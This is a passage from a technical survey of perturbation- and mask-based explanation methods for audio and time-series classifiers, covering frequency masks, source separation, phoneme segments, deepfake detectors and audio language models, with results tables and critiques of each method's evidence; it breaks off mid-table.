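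Mishra and colleagues also compared SoundLIME with saliency maps, which use the network's gradients to find the points of the spectrogram where a small change would affect the output most. They measured agreement as the share of points strongly highlighted by the saliency map that fell inside SoundLIME's top three blocks. Agreement averaged 46.5% over 1,349 excerpts, with some at 100% and others below 10%. The average is well above the 12.5% expected from evenly scattered points, since three blocks cover an eighth of the spectrogram, but it doesn't show which method is right when they differ. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas SoundLIME replaces whole blocks. They suggest that agreement is low where the network is too nonlinear for a linear surrogate to imitate.

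SoundLIME's explanations also changed between runs on the same excerpt. The researchers explained each excerpt five times and counted the different blocks that appeared among the top three. This count could range from three, if every run chose the same blocks, to 15, if no block was repeated. It fell as they drew more masks, but the running time rose in proportion, to about five minutes per explanation with 10,000 masks. They considered 1,000 masks a reasonable compromise. Drawing more masks reduces only sampling error, so a stable explanation can still be wrong if the linear surrogate fits badly.

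### Random masks over frequencies

The network that SoundLIME explains takes a spectrogram as input, so the explainer can alter the spectrogram directly. Many time series classifiers take the raw signal instead. To explain them in terms of frequency, the explainer has to transform the signal, remove some of its frequency content, and transform the rest back before running the model.

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, did this by adapting RISE, an explainer for images. FreqRISE draws random masks over the signal's frequencies or over the cells of its spectrogram, and sets the removed values to zero. A unit's score is the model's average output over the masks that keep that unit:

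$$R_k = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[z_k]} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f\bigl(h_x(z^{(n)})\bigr)\, z^{(n)}_k$$

Here $N$ is the number of masks and $z^{(n)}$ is the $n$th mask. FreqRISE doesn't fit a surrogate, but its scores are related to LIME's. If each unit has an even chance of being kept, independently of the others, then $R_k$ approaches the model's average output over all masks plus half of the unit's Banzhaf value. FreqRISE therefore ranks units in the same order as LIME with equal weights and no penalty. Irrelevant units have a Banzhaf value of zero, so they all score the average output rather than zero.

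The first test used synthetic signals made of 10 to 50 sine waves. The class depended on which of four particular frequencies were present. FreqRISE ranked the relevant frequencies first in every case, both for a network trained on clean signals and for one trained on noisy signals. Integrated gradients was 99.1% correct on the first network and 52.4% correct on the second. The test is limited because its correct answer included only relevant frequencies that were present. The absence of a frequency also helps determine the class, but an absent frequency can't receive credit because replacing it with zero changes nothing.

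The second test used AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits. One network identified the digit and another identified the speaker's sex. Brüsch and colleagues removed the highest-scored 5% to 50% of units and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence in the true class. A smaller area indicates a better explanation.

| Units | Digit | Speaker's sex |
|---|---|---|
| Moments in time | 0.207 | 0.266 |
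| Frequencies | 0.119 | 0.226 |
| Time-frequency cells | 0.076 | 0.230 |

Time-frequency cells worked best for digits. Brüsch and colleagues had expected this, because a digit depends on both the frequencies in its sounds and their order. Adding time didn't help for the speaker's sex, which depends mostly on average pitch. On that task, FreqRISE with time-frequency cells did worse than integrated gradients, which scored 0.212. Scores from different domains aren't strictly comparable, since removing 10% of a recording's moments damages it differently from removing 10% of its frequencies. Brüsch and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method can determine the right domain for an explanation, so experts have to choose it.

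### Learning which bands to keep

FreqRISE needed 10,000 masks per spoken digit. In *FLEXtime* (2024), Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues replaced random sampling with optimisation. FLEXtime splits the signal with a bank of filters, each of which lets through one frequency band. It then gives each band a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values by gradient descent to minimise

$$-f(x)\log f(x^m) + \lambda \max(\bar m - \rho,\, 0), \qquad x^m = \sum_{k=1}^{d} m_k x^{(k)}$$

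The first term penalises a loss of confidence in the class, and the second penalises keeping too much of the signal. Here $\bar m$ is the average mask value, $\rho$ is the share of the signal that FLEXtime can keep without a penalty, usually 5% to 15%, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The final mask values are the scores. Like InteDisUX, FLEXtime needs the network's gradients.

Unlike Shapley values, these scores come from a search for a small set of bands that is enough to preserve the prediction. FLEXtime's mask has to keep two bands if the network needs both, but if either is enough, the penalty may lead the mask to drop one, which makes a redundant band look irrelevant. Bands that count against the class also tend to get scores near zero, so the reader can't distinguish them from bands the model ignores.

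Brüsch and colleagues tested FLEXtime by keeping only the top tenth of frequencies and measuring the average probability of the true class. FreqMask, their simpler alternative, learns a mask over individual Fourier frequencies.

| Task | Random | Integrated gradients | FreqRISE | FreqMask | FLEXtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's sex | 0.606 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.795 | 0.968 |
| Spoken digit | 0.207 | 0.604 | 0.858 | 0.557 | 0.907 |
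| Physical activity | 0.245 | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.845 | 0.854 |
| Epileptic seizure | 0.819 | 0.937 | 0.933 | 0.861 | 0.928 |
| Abnormal heartbeat | 0.811 | 0.715 | 0.862 | 0.888 | 0.868 |
| Sleep stage | 0.289 | 0.714 | 0.638 | 0.619 | 0.746 |

FLEXtime had the highest value on three tasks and was close to the best on the others. The seizure and heartbeat results are weak evidence about which explainer is best, because keeping even a random tenth of the frequencies gave a probability above 0.8. Brüsch and colleagues chose FLEXtime's number of filters, filter length and $\rho$ by maximising the same measure on validation data. This is a legitimate way to tune it, but it gives FLEXtime an advantage over methods that weren't tuned this way.

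For a recording of "six", FLEXtime unexpectedly highlighted high frequencies that integrated gradients and FreqRISE had not clearly identified. The network still recognised the digit from those frequencies alone, so they were sufficient, though the low frequencies might have been sufficient too.

For brain recordings from sleeping people, the average explanation for one stage of light sleep peaked near 3 Hz and 13 Hz. The second peak matches sleep spindles, short bursts at 12 to 14 Hz that help experts identify this stage. The average explanation for wakefulness lacked the expected activity at 8 to 13 Hz, and Brüsch and colleagues suggest that the electrode, at the front of the head, may have recorded little of it. Agreement with medical knowledge makes the explanations more plausible, but a network could separate the stages by signs that doctors don't use.

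FLEXtime does not show when the important frequencies occur. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) extends it to time-frequency cells with a method called XACT. XACT's objective also penalises abrupt changes in the mask along the time or frequency axis, and high mask values where the signal has almost no energy. On synthetic data, XACT highlighted fewer spurious features than the other methods tested. On two real datasets, no method was best on every measure.

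### Cells and larger regions in time series

*Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) introduces SpectralX, which lets LIME, Kernel SHAP or RISE work on spectrogram cells. SpectralX computes these cells with a short-time Fourier transform, which processes the signal frame by frame. The explainer replaces some cells, and an inverse transform converts the result back to a signal for the classifier.

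Chung and colleagues also added their own explainer, Feature Importance Approximations. Its deletion version removes random sets of ten cells in 2,000 copies, finds the cell whose removal lowers the class probability most on average, adds it to a list and starts another round. The insertion version instead adds cells to a background signal, and the combined version uses both methods. All three versions apply the same masks to every recording in a class, so the result describes the class and may not fit any one recording.

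The paper compared cells with time segments on nine UCR datasets. The table shows how far the class probability fell after removing the highest-scored segment or cell, with the standard deviation across three classifiers.

| Explainer | Time segments | Time-frequency cells |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.139 ± 0.05 | 0.146 ± 0.06 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.131 ± 0.02 | 0.128 ± 0.06 |
| RISE | 0.135 ± 0.04 | 0.143 ± 0.05 |
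| Chung and colleagues, combined | 0.147 ± 0.04 | 0.154 ± 0.08 |

The differences are much smaller than the spread, so they don't establish that cells are better. But Chung and colleagues point out that time segments have an advantage in this test, because removing a segment takes out every frequency, while removing a cell takes out only one band. Removing cells has a similar effect while taking out less of the signal, which counts in favour of cells.

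They also report that adding noise changed explanations less with cells than with time segments. For LIME, the share of the top eight features that stayed the same was 0.69 with cells and 0.58 with time segments. But they added noise to the raw signal in one case and to the spectrogram's magnitudes in the other, so the two figures come from different tests. In a user study, 20 graduate students ranked the combined method's explanations first 46.6% of the time, about twice as often as any other method's. This result measures which explanations people prefer and is little evidence of faithfulness.

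A single cell is often too small to contain a meaningful event. Wang, Zhang and Li (2025), in *TF-LIME*, demonstrate this with a steady 50 Hz signal and a burst at 80 Hz that lasts a fifth of a second. To remove the burst, they had to mask a block that covered its whole duration and some neighbouring frequencies, because a short-time Fourier transform spreads a tone over several cells. TF-LIME therefore groups cells into regions before it runs LIME:

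1. In each frame, find the frequencies where the energy peaks.
2. Cluster peaks that have similar frequency and strength.
3. Split a cluster wherever there is a gap in time.
4. Extend each region to neighbouring frequencies until the energy falls too low.
5. Divide what remains of the spectrogram into equal blocks.

In Wang and colleagues' worked example, a spectrogram has nine frames. One frequency has a strong tone in the first three and last three frames and a weaker peak in the middle three, where a second frequency also has a strong tone. Clustering gives three groups. The next step splits the first tone's group in two because it has a gap in the middle, which makes four regions. TF-LIME then draws 500 masks over the regions, inverts each altered spectrogram and fits a linear surrogate. Like LIMESegment, it weights the altered copies by dynamic time warping.

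They tested this on synthetic signals in which tones at 5, 20 and 40 Hz could each be present or absent in either half of the signal. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.83 for TF-LIME and 0.64 for LIME on individual cells. With noisier signals, the values were 0.75 and 0.59. The test favoured TF-LIME because its segmentation suits steady tones that switch on and off. Both methods also used 500 masks, although LIME had many more units to score. Part of the gain may therefore come from having fewer segments. A fixed grid with the same number of blocks would have separated this effect from the benefit of TF-LIME's segmentation.

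TF-LIME's lead was smaller on ECGs, where it scored 0.49, compared with 0.47 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces relevance back through the network, and 0.38 for LIME on cells. The database labels each heartbeat's type, but in describing the experiment, Wang and colleagues don't explain how they decided which time-frequency regions were correct.

### Precision in time or in frequency

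No choice of grid can make a short-time Fourier transform precise in both directions. If the sampling rate is $s$ and each frame has $n$ samples, a frame lasts $n/s$ seconds and the frequencies it measures are $s/n$ apart:

$$\Delta t \cdot \Delta f = \frac{n}{s} \cdot \frac{s}{n} = 1$$

For AudioMNIST, FreqRISE used frames of 455 samples at 8,000 samples per second, so each frame lasts 57 milliseconds and its frequencies are 17.6 Hz apart. A 10-millisecond frame would locate a click more precisely, but its frequencies would be 100 Hz apart, too far to distinguish most male voices by pitch. Cutting the spectrogram into smaller pieces can't recover detail lost in the framing.

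The frame length also affects the test results. Chung and colleagues varied it for one set of heart recordings and again measured the fall in class probability after removing the top cell:

| Frame length in samples | LIME | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.043 | 0.042 |
| 64 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| 128 | 0.155 | 0.159 |

Longer frames give fewer positions in time but more frequencies, and successive frames always overlapped by half, so the total number of cells hardly changed. Chung and colleagues describe performance as relatively consistent across frame lengths, but the effect of the top cell more than doubled from 64 to 128 samples. This is probably because heart signals contain a lot of slow variation. A longer frame gathers more of it into one low-frequency cell, and removing that cell changes a longer stretch of the recording.

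Wavelet transforms compare the signal with stretched and compressed copies of a short wave, using short copies for high frequencies and long ones for low frequencies. They can therefore locate a brief, high-frequency event precisely in time and measure the frequency of a slow oscillation precisely. The trade-off between time and frequency precision remains, because they can't locate a low-frequency event precisely in time. Frehr and colleagues tested XACT with two wavelet transforms and the short-time Fourier transform. In one 15-second sleep recording, a peak about four seconds in stood out clearly in the continuous wavelet transform but was hard to see in the other two transforms.

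Selecting very narrow bands can also create artefacts. Brüsch and colleagues isolated the frequencies from 124 to 130 Hz in a recording of the word "one" by setting all the others to zero. This produced spurious oscillations, especially in the first 2,800 samples (about a third of a second). A sharp cut in frequency spreads a sound out in time, so part of a word can appear where the original recording was quiet. A filter with gradual edges avoided the oscillations, so FLEXtime uses such filters. However, gradual edges make neighbouring bands overlap, so removing one band doesn't completely remove the frequencies near its edges.

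### Turning a masked spectrogram back into sound

Each cell of a short-time Fourier transform contains a magnitude, which is how strong the frequency is, and a phase, which is where in its cycle the wave starts. A spectrogram picture shows only the magnitude. Chung and colleagues list three conditions for recovering an unaltered signal exactly: the frames must overlap suitably, the forward and inverse transforms must use the same window function (the curve that fades each frame in and out), and the inverse transform must receive both magnitude and phase.

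These conditions guarantee that transforming a signal and then inverting the transform adds no distortion, but not that masking a cell removes all of its sound. Overlapping frames store the same moment several times, so when the explainer empties one frame, the neighbouring frames still contain part of the sound. With half-overlapping frames and the usual smooth window, removing one frame silences the signal at the frame's centre but leaves it at half amplitude a quarter of the way in from either end of the frame.

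The more frames overlap, the more of the sound remains when one is removed. FreqRISE's frames on AudioMNIST start every 35 samples, so each moment appears in 13 of them. With the usual inverse transform, emptying one frame would lower the signal by only about a fifth at the frame's centre, and by less elsewhere. An explainer that removed single frames could therefore give an important moment a low score. Brüsch and colleagues instead drew masks on a coarse 25 by 25 grid and smoothed them, which removes many neighbouring cells together.

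Filling a region with something other than zero requires a phase for the filler. Keeping the phase of the removed sound preserves some of its timing, while a random phase can add noise and abrupt changes. The choice affects how the explanation sounds to a listener, but not a model that takes in only magnitudes. SoundLIME's mel-spectrogram has no phase and merges neighbouring frequencies, so playing a block requires borrowing or estimating the missing information. The resulting audio may include details that the network never received.

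### Rectangles that cut through a voice

A voice doesn't fit neatly into one rectangular segment of a spectrogram. When a man speaks at a pitch of 120 Hz, his voice also has energy at 240 Hz, 360 Hz and so on. These multiples, called harmonics, extend over much of the spectrogram. SoundLIME's four rows split the voice's harmonics into four groups, and each row may also contain harmonics of a guitar. Narrower rows can isolate single harmonics, but they divide the voice among even more segments.

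Dividing a voice this way can make pitch seem less important to a classifier than it is. A network can find the pitch from the lowest frequency (the fundamental) or from the spacing between the harmonics above it. If either is enough, removing one band at a time may not change the prediction. In AudioMNIST recordings, FreqRISE put most weight on the fundamental when explaining a prediction of the speaker's sex, while FLEXtime and integrated gradients also marked a harmonic above it. These explanations may all reflect the same use of pitch. Applying the redundancy test described earlier to the fundamental and the higher harmonics would show whether they do.

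Changes in pitch make the problem worse. If the voice rises from 120 to 150 Hz, its fundamental moves by only 30 Hz, but its tenth harmonic moves from 1,200 to 1,500 Hz and may cross several bands. TF-LIME's regions follow concentrations of energy, but they are rectangles. Because the method clusters peaks by frequency, it also tends to put each harmonic in a separate region. In 2017, Mishra and colleagues planned to build segments around audio "objects", so that an explainer could remove a voice with all its harmonics and keep the guitar.

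## Sound sources, words and phonemes as segments

A rectangle cut from a spectrogram rarely isolates one whole sound. Audio explainers can instead use units that people hear as separate, such as an instrument, a word or a single speech sound.

### Leaving instruments out of the mix

In *audioLIME*, Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) argue that people should be able to listen to an explanation of an audio model. They give two reasons why segments designed for images don't suit sound. First, overlapping sounds all remain audible and can share a point in the spectrogram, whereas in a photograph a near object hides whatever is behind it, so each pixel belongs to one object. Second, the parts of a single sound, such as a singer's harmonics, need not touch in the spectrogram.

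audioLIME therefore starts with a source separator, a program that estimates the individual sounds in a mixture. One such program, Spleeter, can split a song into vocals, drums, bass, piano and everything else. If the separator finds $C$ sources and the explainer also cuts the clip into $\tau$ time spans, there are $C \times \tau$ segments. The altered copy for a mask $z$ is the mix of the segments that remain:

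$$h_x(z) = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau} z_{c,j}\,\hat{s}_{c,j}$$

Here $\hat{s}_{c,j}$ is the estimate of source $c$ during span $j$, with silence elsewhere. Suppose the sources are piano, drums, vocals and bass, in that order, and the audio is not split in time. The mask $(0,1,0,1)$ then gives a recording of the drums and bass alone. The rest of the procedure is ordinary LIME.

Such copies still sound like music, and listeners would usually recognise them as the same piece. The model probably also handles them better than copies with rectangular holes in the spectrogram, since its training data is more likely to include songs without a singer than songs with such holes.

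Haunschmid and colleagues compared audioLIME with SoundLIME on two taggers, models that label songs with tags such as "rock". One tagger takes a 29-second spectrogram and the other a 3.69-second waveform. They used 100 songs, 20 for each of five common tags. For each explanation, they passed only the $k$ highest-scoring segments to the tagger and checked whether it still produced the same tag. It did so more often with audioLIME's segments than with SoundLIME's.

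Some of this advantage may come from the kind of segment rather than the ranking, because a few separated instruments resemble a song more than a few spectrogram blocks do. But audioLIME's top segments also did better than segments drawn at random from those with positive scores, so the ranking also helped.

Haunschmid and colleagues also played back some explanations. For a song tagged "female vocalist", the top three segments contained a woman singing. For a "rock" song, the top segments contained drums and distorted guitar. They conclude that the tagger has learned the right concepts for these tags. Two examples aren't enough to establish that, and listeners easily believe explanations that match their expectations, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

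### A classifier with a known flaw

A better test needs a model whose basis for classification is known in advance. For *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) trained networks to distinguish guitar from piano in two-second clips. In the training data, drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano, so a network could classify the clips by detecting drums alone. The clips came from Slakh2100, a collection of 2,100 songs with a separate recording of each instrument, which let the researchers control exactly which instruments each mix contained.

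The networks were over 99% accurate on test clips with the same pairing. But they had evidently learned to detect drums, because when the drums accompanied the piano instead, accuracy fell to 12.6% for mixes that also included bass, and to 4.6% for those with bass and strings.

audioLIME found the flaw. When these networks labelled a clip "guitar" in the reversed test set, drums had the highest score in 99.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the separator and the mix. With four to six sources to choose from, random scores would have put drums first in 17% to 25% of cases. The result was nearly the same when the researchers used the true instrument recordings instead of a separator's estimates.

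This was a favourable case because one source dominated the decision and drums sound very different from the other instruments. The opposite mistake, labelling a guitar without drums as "piano", is harder to explain because it depends on the absence of drums, and an explainer can't remove a source that isn't in the recording.

The second experiment used a sanity check that had exposed problems in several gradient-based explainers. Those explainers produced sensible-looking pictures even for networks with random weights, because the pictures mostly traced edges in the input. Haunschmid and colleagues ran audioLIME on ten untrained networks and counted which source came first in each explanation. The clear preference for drums disappeared. The explanations therefore depend on what a network has learned, although an explainer can pass this check and still rank the sources wrongly for a trained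 network.

These experiments did not split the audio in time, so there were only 16 to 64 possible masks and audioLIME could try them all. An earlier explainer by members of the same group split the spectrogram into about 300 patches and needed 50,000 altered copies for each explanation.

Named sources also make explanations comparable across recordings, since two songs may both have vocals, while the third window of one song does not correspond to the third window of another. Haunschmid and colleagues used named sources to examine a published tagger on six songs with "hip-hop" as their top tag. Across 478 three-second snippets, vocals contributed most to high "hip-hop" predictions, while bass and drums mattered less. The true instrument recordings again gave very similar results.

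### Tracing an error in music emotion

In *Tracing Back Music Emotion Predictions to Sound Sources and Intuitive Perceptual Qualities*, Chowdhury, Praher and Widmer (2021) used audioLIME to find out why a network mispredicted the emotion of hip-hop songs. The network predicts valence (how positive the music feels) and arousal (how energetic it is). It first estimates seven qualities that listeners can judge, such as melodiousness and rhythmic stability, and then combines them linearly, so each quality contributes its value times its weight to the predicted emotion. audioLIME then explains the estimate of a quality in terms of sound sources.

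The surrogates fitted well, with a median $R^2$ of 0.86 and three quarters of them reaching at least 0.78. This was a closer fit than for the heartbeat network described earlier. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a linear surrogate seems to work well when the segments are a handful of instruments.

The network was trained on few hip-hop songs and overestimated their valence. Rhythmic stability made the largest positive contribution to these predictions, and much of the estimated rhythmic stability came from the vocals. Chowdhury and colleagues reasoned that the network wrongly associated the regular rhythm of rapping with positive emotion, when rap conveys emotion mostly through its words. They predicted that rhythmic stability would have less influence on valence in a network trained on more hip-hop. When they trained such a network, the influence fell.

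A successful prediction is better evidence than an explanation that merely sounds reasonable. But this one tests only the link between rhythmic stability and valence, which is already visible in the network's last layer. It doesn't test audioLIME's scores, because Chowdhury and colleagues expected that vocals might still contribute strongly to rhythmic stability after retraining.

### Leaks between sources

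Separation errors distort the scores. Suppose a linear detector responds only to a guitar, but the separator puts a fifth of the guitar's amplitude into the vocal estimate. The guitar then scores 0.8 of the output and the vocals 0.2, although the detector does not respond to singing.

The error can be larger for a nonlinear model. If a tagger recognises a guitar at any volume, the faint guitar in the vocals estimate is enough to produce the tag even when the guitar estimate is missing. Either estimate alone is then enough, so each has a Shapley value of ½. The scores don't reveal the leak, but it may be audible when the separated vocals are played on their own.

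Haunschmid and colleagues found close agreement between separated and true sources, which suggests that leaks did little harm in their experiments. They left a systematic study of separation quality to later work. They also note that separators can add artefacts and handle only a limited number of source types. Spleeter, for example, would probably put an accordion under "other", with everything else that has no category of its own.

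Even perfect separation doesn't show which property of a source matters. A high score for vocals in hip-hop could reflect the rhythm of the delivery, the tone of the voice or the way the recording was produced. One could investigate by changing only one property of the vocals, such as pitch or timing, and returning them to the mix.

### Checking explanations against phoneme positions

Many speech recordings contain only one voice, so separating sources would leave a single segment. These recordings can instead be divided into words, or into phonemes, the smaller units of sound that distinguish one word from another. If there is a transcript, a program called a forced aligner can match it to the recording and estimate when each word or phoneme begins and ends.

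An early adaptation of LIME to speech recognisers, in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023), used short audio frames as its units. The explanations were judged by their size and by their similarity across recognisers. Neither measure shows whether an explanation is right, and correct explanations may differ between recognisers that rely on different parts of a recording.

Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, tested explanations of a system that transcribes speech into phonemes. They used recordings from the TIMIT collection, in which linguists have marked the position of every phoneme, as a reference for checking the explanations. All 630 speakers said the same sentence. The explainer replaced segments of the audio with zeros and recorded whether the phoneme being explained still appeared in the transcript. An explanation counted as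 correct if it ranked the phoneme's actual position highly.

| Version | Segments | Where it masks | Correct segment ranked first | Correct segment in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | linguists' phonemes | whole recording | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| LIME-WS | linguists' phonemes | inside a sliding window | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| LIME-TS | equal 70 ms windows | inside a sliding window | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Random rankings put the correct segment first at most 3% of the time. Limiting the masks to a short stretch helped because masking distant sounds, which rarely affect how the system transcribes a phoneme, wastes queries.

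Surprisingly, replacing the linguists' boundaries with a fixed grid produced the larger improvement. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of it to the scoring rule. A phoneme that crosses a grid line overlaps two or more windows, and ranking any one of them highly counts as a success. They say nearly 40% of phonemes cross a grid line. The share could be higher, because the average phoneme segment lasts 78 milliseconds and any phoneme longer than 70 milliseconds must overlap at least two windows. The experiment supports masking close to the phoneme, but it doesn't show that a fixed grid is better than phoneme boundaries.

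The reference answer is limited too, because it records only where a phoneme occurs, while a recogniser may also use neighbouring sounds and learned patterns of phoneme order. An explanation that highlights the previous vowel would fail the test even if the recogniser used that vowel.

### Whole words and repeated training

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested whether explanations are consistent across similar models. For each of three tasks (identifying the speaker, the speaker's gender and the intent of a spoken command), they trained nine versions of the speech network wav2vec2, changing only the random seed. All versions were at least 99% accurate and agreed on nearly every recording. The researchers assumed that such similar models use similar evidence, so a reliable explainer should highlight the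 same parts of a recording for each of them. They measured the overlap between the top 20% of units in each pair of explanations, which would be about 20% by chance.

With segments of 10 milliseconds, LIME was barely more consistent than chance in most cases. A three-second command has 300 such segments, so sampling noise alone could disturb the ranking. Integrated gradients was usually the most consistent method, but its overlap was below 50% for most tasks. Summing or averaging the fine-grained scores within each word didn't solve the problem.

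Removing whole words helped only for intent, where explanations of spoken commands became much more consistent than when the researchers averaged fine scores over the same words. This is direct evidence that scoring a segment as a unit can give a different result from adding up the scores of its parts. The improvement was smaller for the "location" part of the command, and Shen and colleagues suggest that some commands contain redundant clues to the location.

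Word segments didn't give consistent results for speaker or gender, which a network can recognise from clues throughout the recording. Networks that rely on different clues should get different explanations, so the inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is wrong. Redundant clues also affect *How phonemes contribute to deep speaker models?* (2024), which blurs seven consecutive frames at a time and measures the drop in the target speaker's score. Each drop may be small because the rest of the recording still identifies the speaker.

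### Irregular segments for speech recognisers

Speech recognisers produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on both the sound and the earlier tokens. The explainer SPES therefore scores spectrogram segments separately for each token. *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) describes how it forms segments by grouping points of similar energy, which isolates features such as harmonics and noise. These segments can follow a harmonic as it rises or falls, unlike rectangular ones. SPES then sets randomly chosen segments to zero and measures the change in the token's probability.

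*The Unheard Alternative* (2025) adapts SPES to explain why a recogniser output one word rather than another. It combines the probabilities of each word's tokens and scores each segment by how masking it changes the relative probability of the two words. If a recogniser outputs "bat" instead of "pat", masking the vowel may make both words less likely, while masking the first consonant may change which is more likely. An ordinary explanation of "bat" could highlight both sounds, but a contrastive explanation should highlight the consonant.

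*Listening with Attention* (2026) notes that there is still no widely adopted method for recognisers that produces explanations that are precise in time, matched to individual tokens and faithful to the model.

### Silence and phonemes in deepfake detection

Deepfake detectors classify speech as genuine or synthetic, and they could base this decision on the words, the pauses or the background. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová et al., 2026) used integrated gradients to find the moments that most influenced three detectors. Three researchers then annotated these moments in 100 recordings. According to the annotations, AASIST relied mainly on silence and background sound, CA-MHFA on short flaws in phonemes, and SLS on word boundaries and the overall spectrum.

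Staněk and colleagues then checked these conclusions by changing the suspected evidence throughout the ASVspoof 5 test set. Two of their four changes altered the detectors' internal representation of the sound. One moved silent frames most of the way towards the average silence in genuine speech, and the other replaced high-energy phoneme frames with the average of their nearest unmasked neighbours. The first figure in the table is the equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common. The second is the share of fakes that pass as genuine at the detector's original threshold.

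| Change | AASIST | CA-MHFA | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% / 4.1% | 5.3% / 5.3% | 4.0% / 4.0% |
| Silence | 5.1% / 99.99% | 5.3% / 5.5% | 4.5% / 47.0% |
| High-energy phonemes | 17.8% / 22.4% | 5.2% / 5.1% | 4.0% / 5.6% |

After the change to silence, AASIST accepted almost every fake, which Staněk and colleagues take as confirmation that it relies on silence. However, its equal error rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%, so with a new threshold it could still separate real speech from fake almost as well as before. The change made nearly all recordings look more genuine but removed little of the information that distinguishes them, which means AASIST is sensitive to silence but doesn't depend on it alone.

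The phoneme result is harder to reconcile with the annotations, which suggested that CA-MHFA focused on phonemes. The experiment doesn't confirm this, since the change hardly affected CA-MHFA but more than quadrupled AASIST's equal error rate. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST detected the artificial smoothing and that CA-MHFA relied instead on other consonants and word boundaries. Another possible reason is that the change affected only high-energy frames, whereas the annotators had linked CA-MHFA to sounds such as "s", which often have less energy than vowels.

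A hundred recordings may also be too few to describe a detector. In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared several explainers on large datasets and found that the explanations differed. They also found that conclusions drawn from a limited number of recordings don't necessarily hold for a large collection.

Labelling scores with phoneme names can make weak evidence look more precise than it is. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) uses a forced aligner to divide speech into phonemes and averages the scores from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based explainer, within each one. The result is easy to read, but the method doesn't remove any phonemes to test their effect on the classifier. Shen and colleagues' results are also a reason not to assume that averaging makes the scores reliable.

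### Audio language models

Audio language models answer written questions about a recording, but they can answer correctly without using the recording. A model might guess that a street scene contains a car horn because street scenes often do. *TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with artificial ten-second scenes in which the time of every sound is known. The benchmark has 7,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a sound occurs, how often it occurs and the order of sounds.

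To explain an answer, they replace short windows of the waveform with zeros and estimate Shapley values from the change in the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then compare the scores with the times of the sounds that the question is about. If the target sounds $G_T$ occupy $|G_T|$ of the clip's $T$ windows and receive a share $A_T$ of the total score, the density ratio is

$$D_T = \frac{A_T \, T}{|G_T|}$$

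A ratio above 1 means that the target has a higher average score than the whole clip. Morais and colleagues call such a target grounded.

Across five models, the scores highlighted the right part of the recording for most wrong answers. Morais and colleagues conclude that the models often locate the relevant sound but fail to interpret it or use it in the answer. Explanations that show only where the evidence is would make the reasoning behind these errors look valid.

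The threshold for "grounded" is low, though. A two-second target that receives 25% of the total score has a ratio of 1.25 and counts as grounded, although 75% of the score lies elsewhere. Counting questions pose a further difficulty because the correct answer also depends on the sound's absence outside the target.

### Training a network to produce the explanation

Another way to make listenable explanations is to train a second network to extract the relevant sound. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) describes the resulting explanations as more faithful, but the explainer itself as harder to interpret.

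In *LMAC-TD*, Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) train a network that uses a recording and signals from inside the classifier to produce a new recording containing the evidence. Training rewards the network if the classifier gives a similar output for the extracted sound and a different one for the remainder, and penalises it for extracting too much. In their settings, keeping the output similar for the extracted sound has 25 times the weight of making it different for the remainder, so the method, like FLEXtime, may leave out redundant evidence.

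They tested it on a classifier of everyday sounds such as those in the ESC-50 collection, with added background noise. The table shows three of their measures, and higher is better for each. The first is how much the classifier's confidence rises when its input is only the extracted sound.

| Explainer | Increase in confidence | Faithfulness | Input fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
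| Grad-CAM | 8.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| L-MAC (earlier version) | 36.25 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| LMAC-TD | 69.75 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| LMAC-TD without the classifier's internal signals | 46.50 | 0.42 | 0.86 |

In a listening test, 19 people rated nine samples for sound quality and for how well they matched the predicted class. The listeners preferred LMAC-TD to the earlier methods.

LMAC-TD beats SHAP by a large margin, but unlike SHAP, it is trained on an objective very close to what the tests measure. The comparison also leaves out audioLIME and SoundLIME, so we can't tell from it whether a trained explainer is more faithful than one that removes separated sources.

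The last row of the table shows results for an explainer that doesn't receive the classifier's internal signals. It uses the classifier only during training and explains new recordings from the sound alone. Yet its faithfulness score is the same as with the signals, and its input fidelity is almost as high. High scores on these two measures therefore don't show that an explanation reflects how the classifier processed that particular recording. audioLIME, by contrast, runs the classifier on altered copies of every recording it explains.

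## What fills the gap when a segment is removed

Removing a time window or a block of a spectrogram leaves a gap, and most classifiers can't accept an input that has a gap or is shorter than usual. But when one instrument in a mix is muted, the others keep playing, so the model still receives something like ordinary music.

*Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (Mishra, Benetos and colleagues, 2020) studies a singing detector that takes exactly 115 spectrogram frames, about 1.6 seconds of sound. Deleting a tenth of the frames would leave about 103, too few for the network. Retraining it on shorter inputs wouldn't help, because the explanation would then describe a different model. The explainer therefore replaces the frames with other values, on the assumption that this filler has little influence of its own. The paper treats this assumption as a hypothesis to test, since it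 may hold for only some fillers. Even in a linear model, no filler is neutral, because a segment's score measures the effect of its values compared with the filler's.

### What each filler compares the segment with

| Filler | What the score compares the segment with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
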